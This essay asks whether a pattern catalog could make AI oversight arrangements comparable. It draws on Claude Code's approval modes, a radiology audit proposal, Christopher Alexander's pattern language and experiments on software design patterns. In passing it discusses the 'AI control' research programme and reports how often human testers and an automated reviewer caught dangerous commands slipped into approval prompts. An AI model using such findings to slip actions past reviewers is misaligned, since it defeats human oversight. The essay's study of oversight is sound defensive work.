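# Could a Catalog of Oversight Patterns and Anti-Patterns Make AI Control Proposals Comparable?

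## Oversight arrangements, patterns and what comparison requires

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system does and stepping in when something goes wrong. Companies, hospitals, regulators and researchers have proposed many ways to organise it, mostly in the vocabulary of their own fields. A pattern catalog is a collection of recurring solutions, or recurring mistakes, described in the same format. Programmers have used such catalogs for decades, and several groups have begun to write them for AI. If a catalog worked for oversight, readers could tell which of two proposals from different fields does better, or whether they are the same idea under two names.

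Two cases give a sense of the difficulty. Claude Code is a program from the company Anthropic in which an AI model writes and runs code on a developer's computer. In the setting that Anthropic calls Manual mode, the program stops and asks the developer before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The developer reads the proposed command and accepts or refuses it, and until then the command does not run. (Manual mode is no longer the usual starting point. Interactive sessions now begin in a mode where a second AI model does the reviewing, unless the user chooses otherwise.)

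The other case comes from British radiology. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article, considers software that reads chest X-rays and issues the report itself when it finds nothing wrong. Hospitals ordinarily check the quality of reporting through discrepancy audits, which look for errors in radiologists' reports, and those audits disappear once radiologists no longer write the reports. The article suggests replacing them by having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the software called normal, as a continuing check on its performance.

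It is hard to say which of these is the better oversight, because each description leaves out the most important fact in the other. Anthropic's documentation covers modes, prompts and rules that allow or block particular commands, while the radiology article covers drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients, scanners or reporting standards change. The developer judges one command before it runs. The radiologist judges a scan whose report may have gone out a week earlier, and this work mainly produces an estimate of how often the software errs.

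Both are *oversight arrangements*, meaning the people, tools, rules and powers by which humans monitor an AI system and can intervene in what it does. A *control proposal* is an oversight arrangement that someone has described before or apart from its use. The X-ray audit is a control proposal, while Manual mode is an arrangement that developers can switch on today. I use "control proposal" broadly, to include both a hospital's staffing rule and proposals from the research programme called "AI control", which works on safeguards meant to hold even if a model is uncooperative.

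### Where the human stands

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "oversight" from "control", which writers on AI often treat as synonyms, by timing and level of organisation. Control happens before or during operation and is part of running the system, such as a programmed limit or a person who can shut the system down. Oversight happens after the fact, at the level of management and policy, or both. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight more often aims to detect them, repair the damage or give someone a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent failures only through some control. An alarm for unusual behaviour, for example, prevents nothing unless the person who hears it can stop the system. Under this distinction, Manual mode is control and the X-ray audit is oversight.

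The distinction between oversight and control can blur when one person does both. Manheim and Homewood also describe "active oversight", in which a person monitors the system in real time. They classify the monitoring as oversight and the intervention it triggers as control.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) sort oversight arrangements by the human's causal role, based on what would happen if the human contributed nothing. If no output could then take effect, the human is "in the loop" and works like a gate. If the system would still produce its output, but the human could prevent, change or override it from outside, the human is "on the loop" and works like a switch. The two can look almost identical on a screen. Suppose one system makes a payment only if a clerk approves it, while another makes the payment after a minute unless the clerk objects. If the clerk falls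 asleep, only the second system still pays. Baum and Laux argue that the clerk's role differs in kind between the two systems, whereas a well-known scale of automation from 2000 puts them on neighbouring steps, as if the second merely had a little more authority.

They divide on-the-loop involvement further, by when the human can act:

- *Synchronous*: the human can intervene before a particular output takes effect, as an operator at a live dashboard can.
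- *Asynchronous*: the human reviews past outputs and can change only how the system behaves from then on.
- *Anticipatory*: the human sets limits in advance for a system in a particular use, and revises them in the light of how it behaves.

Whether an arrangement is synchronous or asynchronous depends on whether the hospital waits for the check, not on how long the check takes. A hospital that held back every "normal" report until a weekly review would have a slow synchronous arrangement. In the audit that the radiology article suggests, radiologists check reports that the software has already made, so the arrangement is asynchronous, at least if the hospital does not wait for the check.

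*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of a real asynchronous arrangement. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read anonymised logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. Their feedback could not change an answer that a student had already read, and the assistant received only one update based on their collective feedback. Baum and Laux's classification puts these tutors in the same position as the auditing radiologists, a similarity that readers would miss from the original descriptions alone.

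The answer still depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the process. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks its driver before changing lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes. For braking, the driver can at most adjust the sensitivity beforehand. In manual mode, the developer is likewise a gate for every command that raises a prompt, and at best a switch for actions the program takes without one.

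The two schemes also classify some arrangements differently. For example, Claude Code lets a developer write a rule that blocks certain commands in every mode. Under Manheim and Homewood's definitions, this rule is a form of control because it is a technical limit set in advance. Under Baum and Laux's, it is anticipatory involvement from outside the loop if the developer can revisit it, and it can be part of human oversight if the developer also monitors what the system does. Readers therefore need to check which definition of "oversight" a proposal uses.

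According to Baum and Laux, an overseer must be prepared to monitor the system and be in a position to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. Being an approval gate is not enough, because a person who clicks "approve" on everything neither monitors nor intervenes, whether from indifference or from approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with repeated requests.

The question is somewhat urgent because the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that overseers must be able to override an output and bring the system to a safe halt. The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets its start at 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification,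 and at 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I. From then on, an authority deciding whether one company's arrangement is effective will want to know how it compares with others.

### Patterns, anti-patterns and their parts

A *pattern* is a named description of a recurring problem, the context in which it arises and the core of a solution that has worked. The architect Christopher Alexander devised the format for buildings and towns. A catalog of oversight patterns might, for example, have an entry called Random Re-reading. The problem is that an AI system works alone and nobody would notice if it slowly got worse. The solution is for a qualified person to regularly redo a random sample of the cases the system handled by itself and compare the answers.

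The entry's *context* is the conditions under which the pattern is said to work. Random Re-reading needs a system that handles many similar cases, a specialist who can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and errors that are still worth finding late. Chest X-rays plausibly meet all three conditions, but a command that deletes a company's only copy of its database fails the last.

*Forces* are the competing demands that the solution has to balance. Radiologists' hours are scarce, which is much of the software's appeal, so the hospital wants a small sample. But a small sample can miss rare errors. If the software overlooks something on one in every 500 scans that it calls normal, a random sample of 300 such scans has about a 55% chance, (499/500)³⁰⁰, of containing none of the errors. A useful entry would show how to choose the sample size and what the hospital gives up with each choice.

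*Known uses* are the real cases that an author cites as evidence that the pattern recurs and works. Pattern writers commonly ask for at least three independent occurrences before they accept that a pattern recurs. On the evidence here, the invented entry, Random Re-reading, has none that fits exactly. The X-ray audit is a proposal, so it does not count. The statistics tutors did review past cases, but not a random sample, and Faas and colleagues found that the tutors stayed unsure whether their interventions mattered.

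An *anti-pattern* is a named, commonly used solution that looks helpful but does more harm than good, paired with a better alternative. The companion entry might be Waiting for Complaints, in which the hospital switches the software on and relies on staff to report incidents. This takes little effort and resembles monitoring, and a month without reports looks like good news. The radiology article warns that it will probably not suffice, because reporting rates for medical device problems are low. The better alternative is Random Re-reading. To count as an anti-pattern, the entry would also have to show that complaint-based monitoring does net harm, for instance because hospitals that use it don't add other checks. That is a stronger claim than that it misses errors, and an author could easily leave it out.

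Patterns form a *pattern language* when they link to one another, so that using one leads to others that complete or support it. For example, the entry for Random Re-reading could point to one called Suspension Threshold, because re-reading is of little use unless somebody has decided what error rate would make the hospital suspend the software. A suspension threshold in turn requires radiologists who can take the work back at short notice. A *catalog* is any collection of patterns or anti-patterns in one format, with or without such links.

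### Four conditions for a comparison

A catalog of oversight patterns and anti-patterns might make proposals comparable, help designers avoid failures by naming them, and let knowledge accumulate by giving people a place to record it. Each of these benefits would need its own evidence. For example, a trial in which designers who know an anti-pattern make fewer mistakes would support the second benefit but not the other two.

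In the following chapters, two oversight arrangements are comparable when their descriptions have the same fields, different assessors classify each arrangement the same way, their results use a common outcome measure, and each description states its context. These four conditions are a working test rather than an established standard.

Without common fields, descriptions of oversight are hard to compare. One supplier might write that a trained operator approves every payment above 1,000 euros, while another writes that its system logs every payment and keeps the log for ten years. The first doesn't say whether it keeps a log, and the second doesn't say whether anyone reads the log and can stop a payment. Manheim and Homewood offer a form that would expose these gaps. It has fields for the method's name, its timing and type, the risks it addresses, what the human does, the conditions that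 make it feasible, the ways it can fail, and the plan for reviewing it. The second supplier would have to fill in the "human involvement" field or leave it visibly blank.

Two people may describe the same arrangement differently even when they fill in the same form. In an example from Manheim and Homewood, a machine on a factory line makes goods and a human inspector rejects the bad ones. An assessor can describe this as an automated process with separate human oversight, or as one larger system with a human in the loop. Both descriptions cover the same machine and inspector, and Manheim and Homewood say that choosing between them is a decision for management that affects how people then run the line. Having two possible descriptions would be a problem for a catalog, because one factory could appear under two headings and look like two arrangements.

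Cohen's kappa is a common measure of how much two assessors agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two assessors sort 20 arrangements into gates and switches and agree on 14 of them, or 70%. If each calls half of the arrangements gates, they would agree on about 50% by chance alone, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. With agreement this low, many of the entries might be in the wrong class, so they would be a poor basis for any claim about which class of arrangement works better.

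An obvious candidate for the common outcome measure is the *catch rate*, the share of harmful actions that an arrangement detects before they take effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two catch rates that can be compared directly. Paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands that the experimenters had slipped into their approval prompts, and the automated reviewer caught 89% of the same commands. The X-ray audit doesn't produce a comparable figure. It measures the share of "normal" reports that were wrong, which describes the software rather than the audit. If the reports have already taken effect when the radiologist looks, the audit's catch rate is zero by definition.

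Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation as a rougher measure for cases where nothing better exists. With invented figures, an audit that samples 5% of the reports, finds 90% of the errors in the sample and reaches 80% of the affected patients in time to help scores 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 3.6%. The same audit scores zero on the other measure, and neither number includes the early warning that the software is getting worse, which is mainly what the hospital wants from the audit.

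Even when two arrangements share a measure, differences in context can make their results hard to compare. Anthropic's testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. A developer reviewing commands that will run on a company's live database has more to lose and may check more carefully. If another firm reported that its senior engineers caught 40% of dangerous commands on live systems, nobody could tell whether its prompt was better or its reviewers were just more worried.

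A change of context can also make an oversight arrangement fail, even when none of its parts change. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose oversight assumes that a passenger could take the wheel in heavy rain or after a sensor failure. The owner then uses the car to send children to school. The sensors, software and handover procedure are the same, but the oversight no longer works because nobody in the car can drive.

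## Alexander's pattern language for buildings and towns

The architect Christopher Alexander wanted to know why old towns and villages so often seemed better to him than modern buildings. His answer, in *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964), was that traditional builders gradually balanced all the forces on a building by making small changes over long periods and correcting whatever did not fit, while a modern architect has to balance them in a single design. Dawes and Ostwald (2017) report in *Christopher Alexander's A Pattern Language* that he then devised a mathematical method for balancing the forces, but it took too much work for all but the largest projects. They add that he also noticed that certain forces kept occurring together. If one designer worked out how to balance such a group, others could reuse the solution and adapt it to their own site.

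These reusable solutions became the patterns. Alexander set up the Center for Environmental Structure in Berkeley, California, to develop them, and in 1977 he, Sara Ishikawa, Murray Silverstein and three other colleagues published 253 of them as *A Pattern Language*. They range from the layout of whole regions to the objects people keep in their rooms, and many are very specific. *Book Review*, on the website GreaterWrong, mentions one limiting parking to nine percent of the land and another limiting buildings to four storeys, because "high buildings make people crazy". Alexander and his colleagues wrote for residents as well as architects, and the book may be the most widely read work on architecture.

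### One pattern in full

Every pattern has the same five parts. The first gives the pattern's name, number, confidence grade and a photograph, and the second lists the larger patterns it helps to complete. The third describes the problem and the evidence, the fourth gives the solution with a diagram, and the fifth lists smaller patterns that complete this one. Pattern 159, *Light on Two Sides of Every Room*, is a good example.

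Larger patterns give the building a rough shape before designers reach pattern 159. The most important of these is Wings of Light (107), which calls for long, narrow wings that daylight can reach. Designers then use pattern 159 to set the exact line of the outer wall, room by room.

The problem is that people with a choice gravitate to rooms with daylight from two sides and leave the others empty. *A Pattern Language* attributes this to glare. If all the windows are on one side, the wall next to them gets little light and looks dark against the sky. The glare makes it hard to see small changes in people's faces, so people in the room understand each other less well. A window on another side lights that wall and softens the contrast. The book cites a 1963 book on lighting for the details. Its bad example is Le Corbusier's apartment block in Marseille, where long, narrow flats get all their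 light from one end.

The evidence that people avoid rooms lit from one side is thinner. The authors call their experiments "rather informal". For several years they checked whether people avoided these rooms in whatever buildings they were in, and asked people what they thought. They invite sceptical readers to do the same, and predict that the rooms readers like will have the pattern. This is a weak test, because readers who have just learned the pattern will be looking for it. A researcher could do better by recording how long people spend in pairs of rooms that differ mainly in their windows, without telling them why.

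The solution is to give every room outdoor space on at least two sides and put windows in both walls. Where that is impossible, two windows side by side are enough for a room up to about eight feet deep, because light bounces off the back wall. A deeper room needs a very high ceiling, very white walls and big, high windows in deep recesses, and the authors warn that this is hard to get right. They also warn against overdoing the pattern, because a wall with too many corners spoils the outdoor space around the building and makes the roof very difficult to build. The competing forces are daylight, which favours a crinkled outline, and the roof and outdoor space, which favour a simple one.

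The entry ends with smaller patterns for the next decisions, such as what the windows should look out on (Windows Overlooking Life, 192) and how to soften the light coming through them (Filtered Light, 238).

### Grading confidence

*A Pattern Language* uses asterisks to show how confident its authors were in each pattern. Two asterisks meant they believed they had found a "true invariant", a property common to all possible ways of solving the problem. One meant they had made progress towards an invariant but others could improve on it, and they advised readers to treat such a pattern with "a certain amount of disrespect". No asterisk meant they were sure they had not found an invariant and offered a solution only to be concrete. They considered even the patterns with two asterisks to be hypotheses.

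A safety catalog could use something similar. The invented entry Random Re-reading, for example, would get no asterisk. Authors could publish a half-tested oversight pattern without presenting it as proven, a hospital choosing between patterns could see which ones it can rely on, and researchers could see where a trial would be most useful.

Alexander's asterisks record what the authors believed but not why, a flaw that a safety catalog should avoid. The text of pattern 159 calls it perhaps the most important pattern for the success of a room, and describes the informal experiments in the next paragraph. A better grade would separate the evidence that a problem occurs from the evidence that the solution works. The grade for Random Re-reading might be "problem: plausible; solution: proposed, no trials". Grades should also carry a date. Dawes and Ostwald report that some of Alexander's patterns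 for car traffic may have suited the 1970s but cannot cope with today's volumes, and AI systems change much faster than traffic does.

### What people built with it

The University of Oregon adopted the method in the 1970s. *The Oregon Experiment* (1975), the companion book about the campus, deals mainly with administration, such as how one large client can grow through many small projects. Patterns are still part of the university's campus plan, so an institution can evidently work with them for decades. We would need a comparison with similar universities to know whether the campus is better than an ordinary master plan would have made it.

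The Eishin campus near Tokyo, which opened in 1985, was a fuller trial because Alexander's team designed and built a whole school. The best-known account is *The Battle for the Life and Beauty of the Earth* (2012), by Alexander and two colleagues. *Assessing the Complex Contributions of Christopher Alexander* (Mehaffy and Haas, 2023) explains that in this book Alexander contrasts his own gradual, adaptive way of building with ordinary urban development, which he thinks cannot produce places that support human life. Because Alexander took part in the project, the book is a better guide to how his team worked than to how the campus compares with others.

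The most useful evidence comes from a much smaller project in Mexicali, Mexico. Alexander's team planned thirty houses there for low-income families but had built only five by 1977, and funding stopped after a change of government. Ruesjas (1997) visited the houses about twenty years later and interviewed the residents and Alexander for *The Mexicali Experimental Project*.

The families had designed their own houses with the patterns and helped to build them. Following the Common Land pattern (67), each gave up part of its plot for a shared area of about 150 square metres in the middle. One family refused and left the project, and another took its place. Residents told Ruesjas that they gathered and talked there in the first years. They began to have doubts after about three years. One family's children frightened the others, vagrants slept there at night, and neighbours fought over who should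 water the plants. The Reyes family then enclosed its house with a brick wall three metres high, and soon all the common land was divided up.

The damage spread to other patterns, in what Ruesjas calls a "break in the chain of patterns". Three houses had their front doors on the common land, so the families had to move the doors, along with their kitchens or living rooms. In the Reyes house, two bedrooms now looked onto a brick wall a metre away and lost much of the daylight that the Wings of Light pattern was meant to provide.

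Alexander and the residents disagree about the cause. He told Ruesjas in 1996 that families need common land and that houses in that part of Mexico were often built around a shared area. He said "it is clear that we failed" and blamed badly placed parking and one family's teenage boys, but he did not think the approach had been wrong. One resident thought replacing the troublesome family would not have helped, because every family has its own idea of how to behave. The same resident knew of no local common area that had worked. Another recalled that the pattern came with the design and "we had to adjust to it". An earlier thesis by Dorit Fromm gives the residents some support, since twenty of the thirty-five homeowners she surveyed in Mexicali had put up fences for protection.

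The five houses show that asking users may not reveal a bad pattern, because the families who stayed had all agreed to the common land beforehand. But five houses are too few to show whether the method works in general.

### The critics and the replies

Dawes and Ostwald collect 28 criticisms of Alexander's theory from the literature and sort them into three tiers. Four concern its basic ideas, fifteen concern how Alexander developed and documented it, and nine concern its use and results. Dawes and Ostwald trace most of the criticisms to Alexander's belief in one right way of building and to his loose idea of science. They think only two apply to pattern languages in general: patterns may be impossible to test rigorously, and a pattern language is cumbersome to use.

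William Saunders, who edited *Harvard Design Magazine*, objected to the communal, easygoing, leisure-filled way of life behind the patterns. He also saw a contradiction in promising people freedom if they obey Alexander's rules. The preface to *A Pattern Language* partly answers him by presenting the book as only one possible language and encouraging readers to improve the patterns. The Harvard Graduate School of Design's *A Pattern Language* (2019) likewise notes that readers can discard the prescriptions at will.

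This reply helps people who design their own homes more than people who live in homes others designed. Alexander used the pattern Bed Alcoves (188) for social housing in Lima. The critic Geoffrey Broadbent said it had produced "stuffy, claustrophobic little cells". The residents preferred the better-ventilated bedrooms of traditional shanties.

Other authors need not share Alexander's taste for communal living. But a catalog of oversight patterns would also contain value judgements, such as how long a patient may wait for a second check, and its authors should state them openly.

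In *Christopher Alexander's pattern language*, Bhatt (2010) reports that academics have often rejected the pattern language as deterministic and authoritarian, although building contractors and do-it-yourself homeowners have widely accepted it. Critics who call it deterministic mean, roughly, that Alexander expects the same space to affect everyone in the same way. Bhatt replies that the language is important because it recognises that people relate to space unconsciously, through patterns in their lives that designers can discern and improve.

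That is a good reason to study how people live, but it doesn't show that any particular pattern describes them correctly. In Mexicali, the habit of fencing one's property could be observed. An oversight catalog would deserve the same criticism if it relied on the assumption that everyone who gets a dashboard will watch it.

Jean-Pierre Protzen, a colleague of Alexander's at Berkeley, argued in 1980 that people who stay within the language can never produce a design radically different from anyone else's. Alexander largely accepted this. He wanted to keep architects from radical experiments and thought adapting patterns to each site left enough room for creativity. Michael Mehaffy replies differently in *Horizons of Pattern Languages* (2011), an essay on the website of the Congress for the New Urbanism (CNU). He thinks many architects mistook the book for a fixed set of prescriptions and either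 applied the 253 patterns or gave up on the method, while programmers freely modified patterns and shared them, even between competing companies.

Mehaffy's reply seems right about the format, since anyone can use it to write new patterns. Protzen's objection also matters less for oversight than for architecture, because a hospital rarely needs its audit to be original. The remaining danger is that designers overlook a good arrangement because it isn't in the catalog.

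Protzen's other main argument is harder to answer. Alexander claimed that a pattern contains only what you cannot avoid "if you really want to solve the problem". If a building did well without the pattern, he could always say that it had not really solved the problem. Alexander came closest to replying in 2002, when he wrote in an exchange with Saunders that science means figuring out how something works, and that footnotes and formal findings are only its trappings. Dawes and Ostwald can accept this if the patterns are hypotheses, but they object that his scientific language makes them look like proven facts. A hypothesis must also be able to fail, and Alexander's wording makes it very hard to show that a pattern has failed. A new catalog could avoid the problem by stating in each entry what result would count against it.

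They may not be able to run the test, however. Some of Alexander's larger patterns would require reorganising a whole economy, and the links between patterns make it hard to test one without the rest. Still, Kaplan and colleagues published an empirical test of one pattern in 1987, and a single oversight pattern would usually be easier to test than a town plan.

Dawes and Ostwald count only two criticisms as general, which is probably too few for anyone planning a new catalog. They trace several other faults to Alexander's personal outlook, but people with different views could easily repeat them. He left key terms vague, offered thin evidence, and never showed that places with more patterns are better. Some of his patterns also contradict each other, and the book doesn't explain which should take precedence. Someone writing an oversight catalog may have ordinary views about science and still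 skip trials of the patterns because they cost too much.

### A list of parts or a language

By the mid-1990s programmers had taken up Alexander's format, largely through *Design Patterns*, a book by four software engineers known as the Gang of Four. In 1996 programmers invited him to speak at one of their main conferences. In his address, *The Origins of Pattern Theory*, Alexander (1996) said that people who used his patterns had improved the daylight in one place or an entrance in another, and had gained more control over their surroundings. Still, he called the buildings "okay, but not profound". He had begun to think so by the late 1970s, around the time his book came out, and did not believe that more or better patterns would help.

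Alexander thought the pattern format gave programmers a useful way to write down ideas so that others could discuss and modify them. But they seemed to him to use it mostly to exchange isolated ideas, and he had seen little evidence that their patterns, taken together, generated coherent programs. He stressed that he knew little about software and might be misreading its literature.

Alexander distinguished a list of good parts from a language that generates a whole. Someone could follow a list's descriptions of a good window, a good entrance and a good roof and still build a house whose best window faces the neighbour's wall. In a pattern language, designers use the links between patterns to see what to settle first and what each decision requires next. Dawes and Ostwald (2020), in *The mathematical structure of Alexander’s A Pattern Language*, count over 1,800 links among the 253 patterns,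 or about seven per pattern. Designers work from large patterns to small ones, so each step adds detail to a building that already has an overall shape.

Alexander compared this to genes, which produce an organism indirectly, without containing a picture of its finished form. He called a language "generative" if the people who use it produce coherent wholes.

Alexander's group tested whether a draft pattern language produced coherent designs by asking people to use it. If the language was for a campus, for example, they asked people to sketch different campuses with it. Many languages failed because the sketches contained good ideas but were not coherent as a whole. The judging was the test's weakness, and Alexander admits that in those years the group was "not very rigorous" about telling good structure from bad.

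Alexander and Mehaffy explain the disappointing buildings differently. Alexander decided that the patterns lacked something more basic, and later replaced them with a theory of geometric "centers" and fifteen properties that he found in all living structure. Mehaffy reports this too, but he thinks the method stalled in architecture because architects treated the patterns as finished and rarely reworked them. If Alexander is right, a more active community of pattern writers would have made little difference. The evidence does not settle who is right, because critics' examples of beautiful places without the patterns and ugly places with them fit either explanation.

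An oversight catalog could fail in the same way. A hospital that adopted Random Re-reading without the linked Suspension Threshold would have a sound audit, but its patients would still be at risk.

Alexander's test would also be easy to reuse. The catalog's developers could ask several teams to design oversight for the same fictional hospital and give the catalog to half of them. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had used it would then look for ways a dangerous error could get through.

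### How far the patterns allow comparison

*A Pattern Language* clearly meets the first of the four comparability conditions. Every entry has the same fields, so readers can compare what two patterns are for.

Recent planning work suggests that this is useful in practice. Mehaffy and Haas describe a study in Kampala, Uganda, where Namwanje and colleagues developed a pattern language for managing wetlands. Some of its patterns came from residents of informal settlements and others from technical and institutional sources, so the format brought together two groups with very different ways of using land. In a Dutch housing renovation, Chen and colleagues tested pattern-based tools to help homeowners communicate and make decisions, with promising results. These projects are evidence that patterns help people talk to each other. To find out whether patterns also lead to better neighbourhoods,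 researchers would have to study the places over time, as Ruesjas did in Mexicali.

The second condition, that different assessors classify a case the same way, is much less certain. Pattern 159 allows a room with windows on only one side if the ceiling is high enough, the walls white enough and the window recesses deep enough. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether such a room has the pattern.

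Alexander's original outcome measure was a "quality without a name", which he considered objective and precise but impossible to name. Around 1980 he found that he could measure something like it by showing people two things, such as two stretches of sidewalk, and asking which made them feel more whole. He reports agreement of 80 to 90%. If that means 85% of people choose the same sidewalk, two people picked at random will agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), compared with 50% by chance. Such agreement shows only that people share a feeling. Experts might agree as often about which of two oversight arrangements feels safer, even if both arrangements miss most harmful actions.

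The patterns' weakness on the fourth condition, a stated context, hurt the project in Mexicali. The patterns have a place for context, but in pattern 159 it mostly lists the larger patterns that come first. The entry doesn't mention climate, although a second wall of windows has different effects in a desert city than in a cool, cloudy one. Alexander also had a reason to care less about local conditions. In a later text, *Pattern languages*, he grants that needs and patterns vary between cultures, but holds that all cultures share a common core, part of which the book describes. A designer who believed that Common Land belonged to this core would have had little reason to ask whether people in Mexicali fence their yards.

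## Design patterns in software and the experiments that tested them

Programmers began to borrow Alexander's format in the late 1980s and later tested individual patterns in controlled experiments. Architects had rarely done this, since it would mean building two versions of a house to see which one a family prefers. Software suits such tests well because researchers can write the same program twice, once with a pattern and once without, and time people as they change each version.

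### The Gang of Four's catalog

Zhang (2011) traces the early history of software design patterns in *An Empirical Assessment of the Software Design Pattern Concept*. Ward Cunningham and Kent Beck wrote five patterns for designing user interfaces in the programming language Smalltalk, and Erich Gamma studied recurring program structures for his doctorate. In 1994 Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides, known as the Gang of Four, published *Design Patterns*.

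The book describes 23 patterns for object-oriented programs. Such a program consists of objects, each of which holds some data together with the operations that work on it. For each kind of object, programmers write a blueprint called a class. The Gang of Four sorted their patterns by purpose:

- *Creational* patterns are about making objects: Abstract Factory, Builder, Factory Method, Prototype and Singleton.
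- *Structural* patterns are about putting objects together: Adapter, Bridge, Composite, Decorator, Facade, Flyweight and Proxy.
- *Behavioural* patterns are about how objects work with each other: Chain of Responsibility, Command, Interpreter, Iterator, Mediator, Memento, Observer, State, Strategy, Template Method and Visitor.

Every entry has the same thirteen fields. Name and Classification comes first, and Also Known As lists any other names. Intent explains what the pattern is for, Motivation works through an example problem, and Applicability describes the situations the pattern suits. Structure gives a diagram of the solution, Participants lists the classes in it, and Collaborations describes how they interact. Consequences covers the benefits and drawbacks. Implementation and Sample Code help the programmer implement the pattern, Known Uses gives examples from real systems, and Related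 Patterns points to other entries.

The template adds separate sections for drawbacks and real examples to Alexander's format. But it drops his asterisks, so readers can't tell how sure the Gang of Four were of each pattern. The known uses show only that programmers keep choosing a solution, when another might have worked better.

### How Observer works

A program might receive a stream of stock trades and show them on two displays, one for prices and one for volumes. In the simplest design, the code that receives each trade also updates the price display and then the volume display. To add a third display, a programmer has to change that code.

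Observer works like a newspaper subscription. The part of the program that receives the trades keeps a list of subscribers, and each display subscribes to it. When a trade comes in, the program notifies every subscriber. A programmer can now add a third display with a single line that subscribes it, and the program can add or remove displays while it is running.

However, the Observer pattern makes the program harder to follow. In the simple version, anyone reading the code for incoming trades can see which displays it updates. In the Observer version, that code contains only an instruction to notify all subscribers, so the reader has to look elsewhere to find out which displays have subscribed.

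### Twenty-nine engineers and four programs

In *A Controlled Experiment in Maintenance Comparing Design Patterns to Simpler Solutions* (2001), Prechelt, Unger and colleagues examined, among other questions, whether this trade is worth making when a program contains a pattern more powerful than the program needs. The participants were 29 professional software engineers in Munich with about four years' experience on average. Fifteen already knew something about patterns.

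The researchers wrote four small programs, each in two versions, one using patterns and the other a simpler design with only the flexibility the program needed. On the first morning, each engineer changed two of the programs, one in each version. They then took a patterns course that ended at noon the next day, and that afternoon they changed the other two. They worked on paper printouts, without a time limit. They knew that the experiment was about the usefulness of patterns but not that the programs came in two versions.

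These are the average times that Prechelt and colleagues report for the main tasks:

| Task (pattern tested) | Pattern version | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Show a second stock display, before the course (Observer) | 46.6 min | 18.5 min |
| Show a second stock display, after the course (Observer) | 20.0 min | 16.2 min |
| Let displays be added while the program runs (Observer) | 15.3 min | 21.4 min |
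| Evaluate a logical formula, before the course (Visitor) | 47.1 min | 52.2 min |
| Evaluate a logical formula, after the course (Visitor) | 42.4 min | 29.5 min |
| Add error correction to a communication channel (Decorator) | 28.8 min | 46.2 min |
| Create a channel with compression and encryption (Decorator) | 6.4 min | 3.0 min |
| Add a plotter to a graphics library (Abstract Factory) | 37.5 min | 32.0 min |

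The differences for the plotter and for the formula before the course were small enough to be chance.

Before the course, engineers whose program used the Observer pattern took two and a half times as long on the first task as those whose program didn't, mostly because they had to work out how the displays got their data. The researchers had expected the pattern group to be faster after the course, but the course only narrowed the gap to about four minutes.

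The second Observer task was to let displays be added while the program runs. Observer already allows this, so the right answer was to change nothing. Engineers whose program used Observer still took about 15 minutes to see this, six minutes less than the others needed to build the feature. The researchers call the comparison unfair, but Observer is meant for this situation, in which a programmer accepts some complexity now to save work later. For engineers who had taken the course, the six minutes saved on the second task would more than offset the four lost on the first. Before the course, engineers lost 28 minutes on the first task, and one such change would not make up for that.

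Decorator had a clearer advantage. It adds features to an object by wrapping it in layers. In the pattern version of the communication program, compression and encryption were separate layers around a plain channel. The simpler version was a single class with a switch for each feature. Engineers with the pattern version could add error correction by writing one more layer, and none of them made a mistake. The others had to insert code at several points in the right order, and 13 of the 15 made a mistake.

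The result reversed when the task was to use the channel rather than extend it. Engineers with the Decorator version had to nest the layers correctly to create a channel that both compressed and encrypted, and six of 14 failed. Everyone with the simpler version succeeded, in half the time. A single verdict on Decorator would hide that it made the program easier to extend but harder to use.

Prechelt and colleagues conclude that programmers who are in doubt should probably use the pattern. Their results support this less firmly than their summary suggests. They report positive effects in most of the nine tasks, but they count a task as positive if the pattern version took no longer than the simpler one, because the programmer then gets the extra flexibility without spending more time. The value of that flexibility depends on how often unexpected requirements come up, which the experiment deliberately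 left out.

### When other researchers repeated the experiment

In *A Controlled Experiment Comparing the Maintainability of Programs*, Vokáč, Tichy and colleagues (2004) used the same four programs and the same course with the same teacher. This time the participants worked on computers and could run their programs. The researchers paid 44 participants, of whom 39 were professionals from 11 companies and the rest were students. Software saved a copy of the code each time a participant tried to compile it, so the researchers could see how participants reached their solutions.

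Observer did better in this experiment. After the course, people with the pattern version needed 48% less time to add the second display than people with the simpler version. Before the course they had needed 52% more, but most of that difference came from one participant who didn't understand the pattern and built an equivalent from scratch. Vokáč and colleagues also re-analysed the 2001 data with their own statistical method, and the results for Observer still differed between the two experiments.

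The results for Visitor moved in the opposite direction. Visitor puts an operation, such as printing a formula, into a separate object that goes through the formula part by part. In 2001 the researchers had judged its effect neutral. In the replication, most people ignored it and changed the program in other ways, although the code contained two examples they could have copied. After the course, four out of ten people tried to use Visitor and only one succeeded. Participants had given the instructor excellent ratings, so their satisfaction with the course was a poor guide to what they could do afterwards.

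The results for Decorator were more alike. People again produced correct solutions more often with the pattern, and after the course they finished in about half the time. Abstract Factory lets a program create a matching set of objects for a particular device. Puzzlingly, people who had taken the course needed 62% longer with the pattern version than people who had not.

The disagreements are hard to explain because the replication differed from the original in several ways. Its participants were paid, came from many companies, knew less about patterns at the start and had to produce code that ran. Zhang points out that any of these changes could have caused the different results, and recommends repeating an experiment as exactly as possible before varying it.

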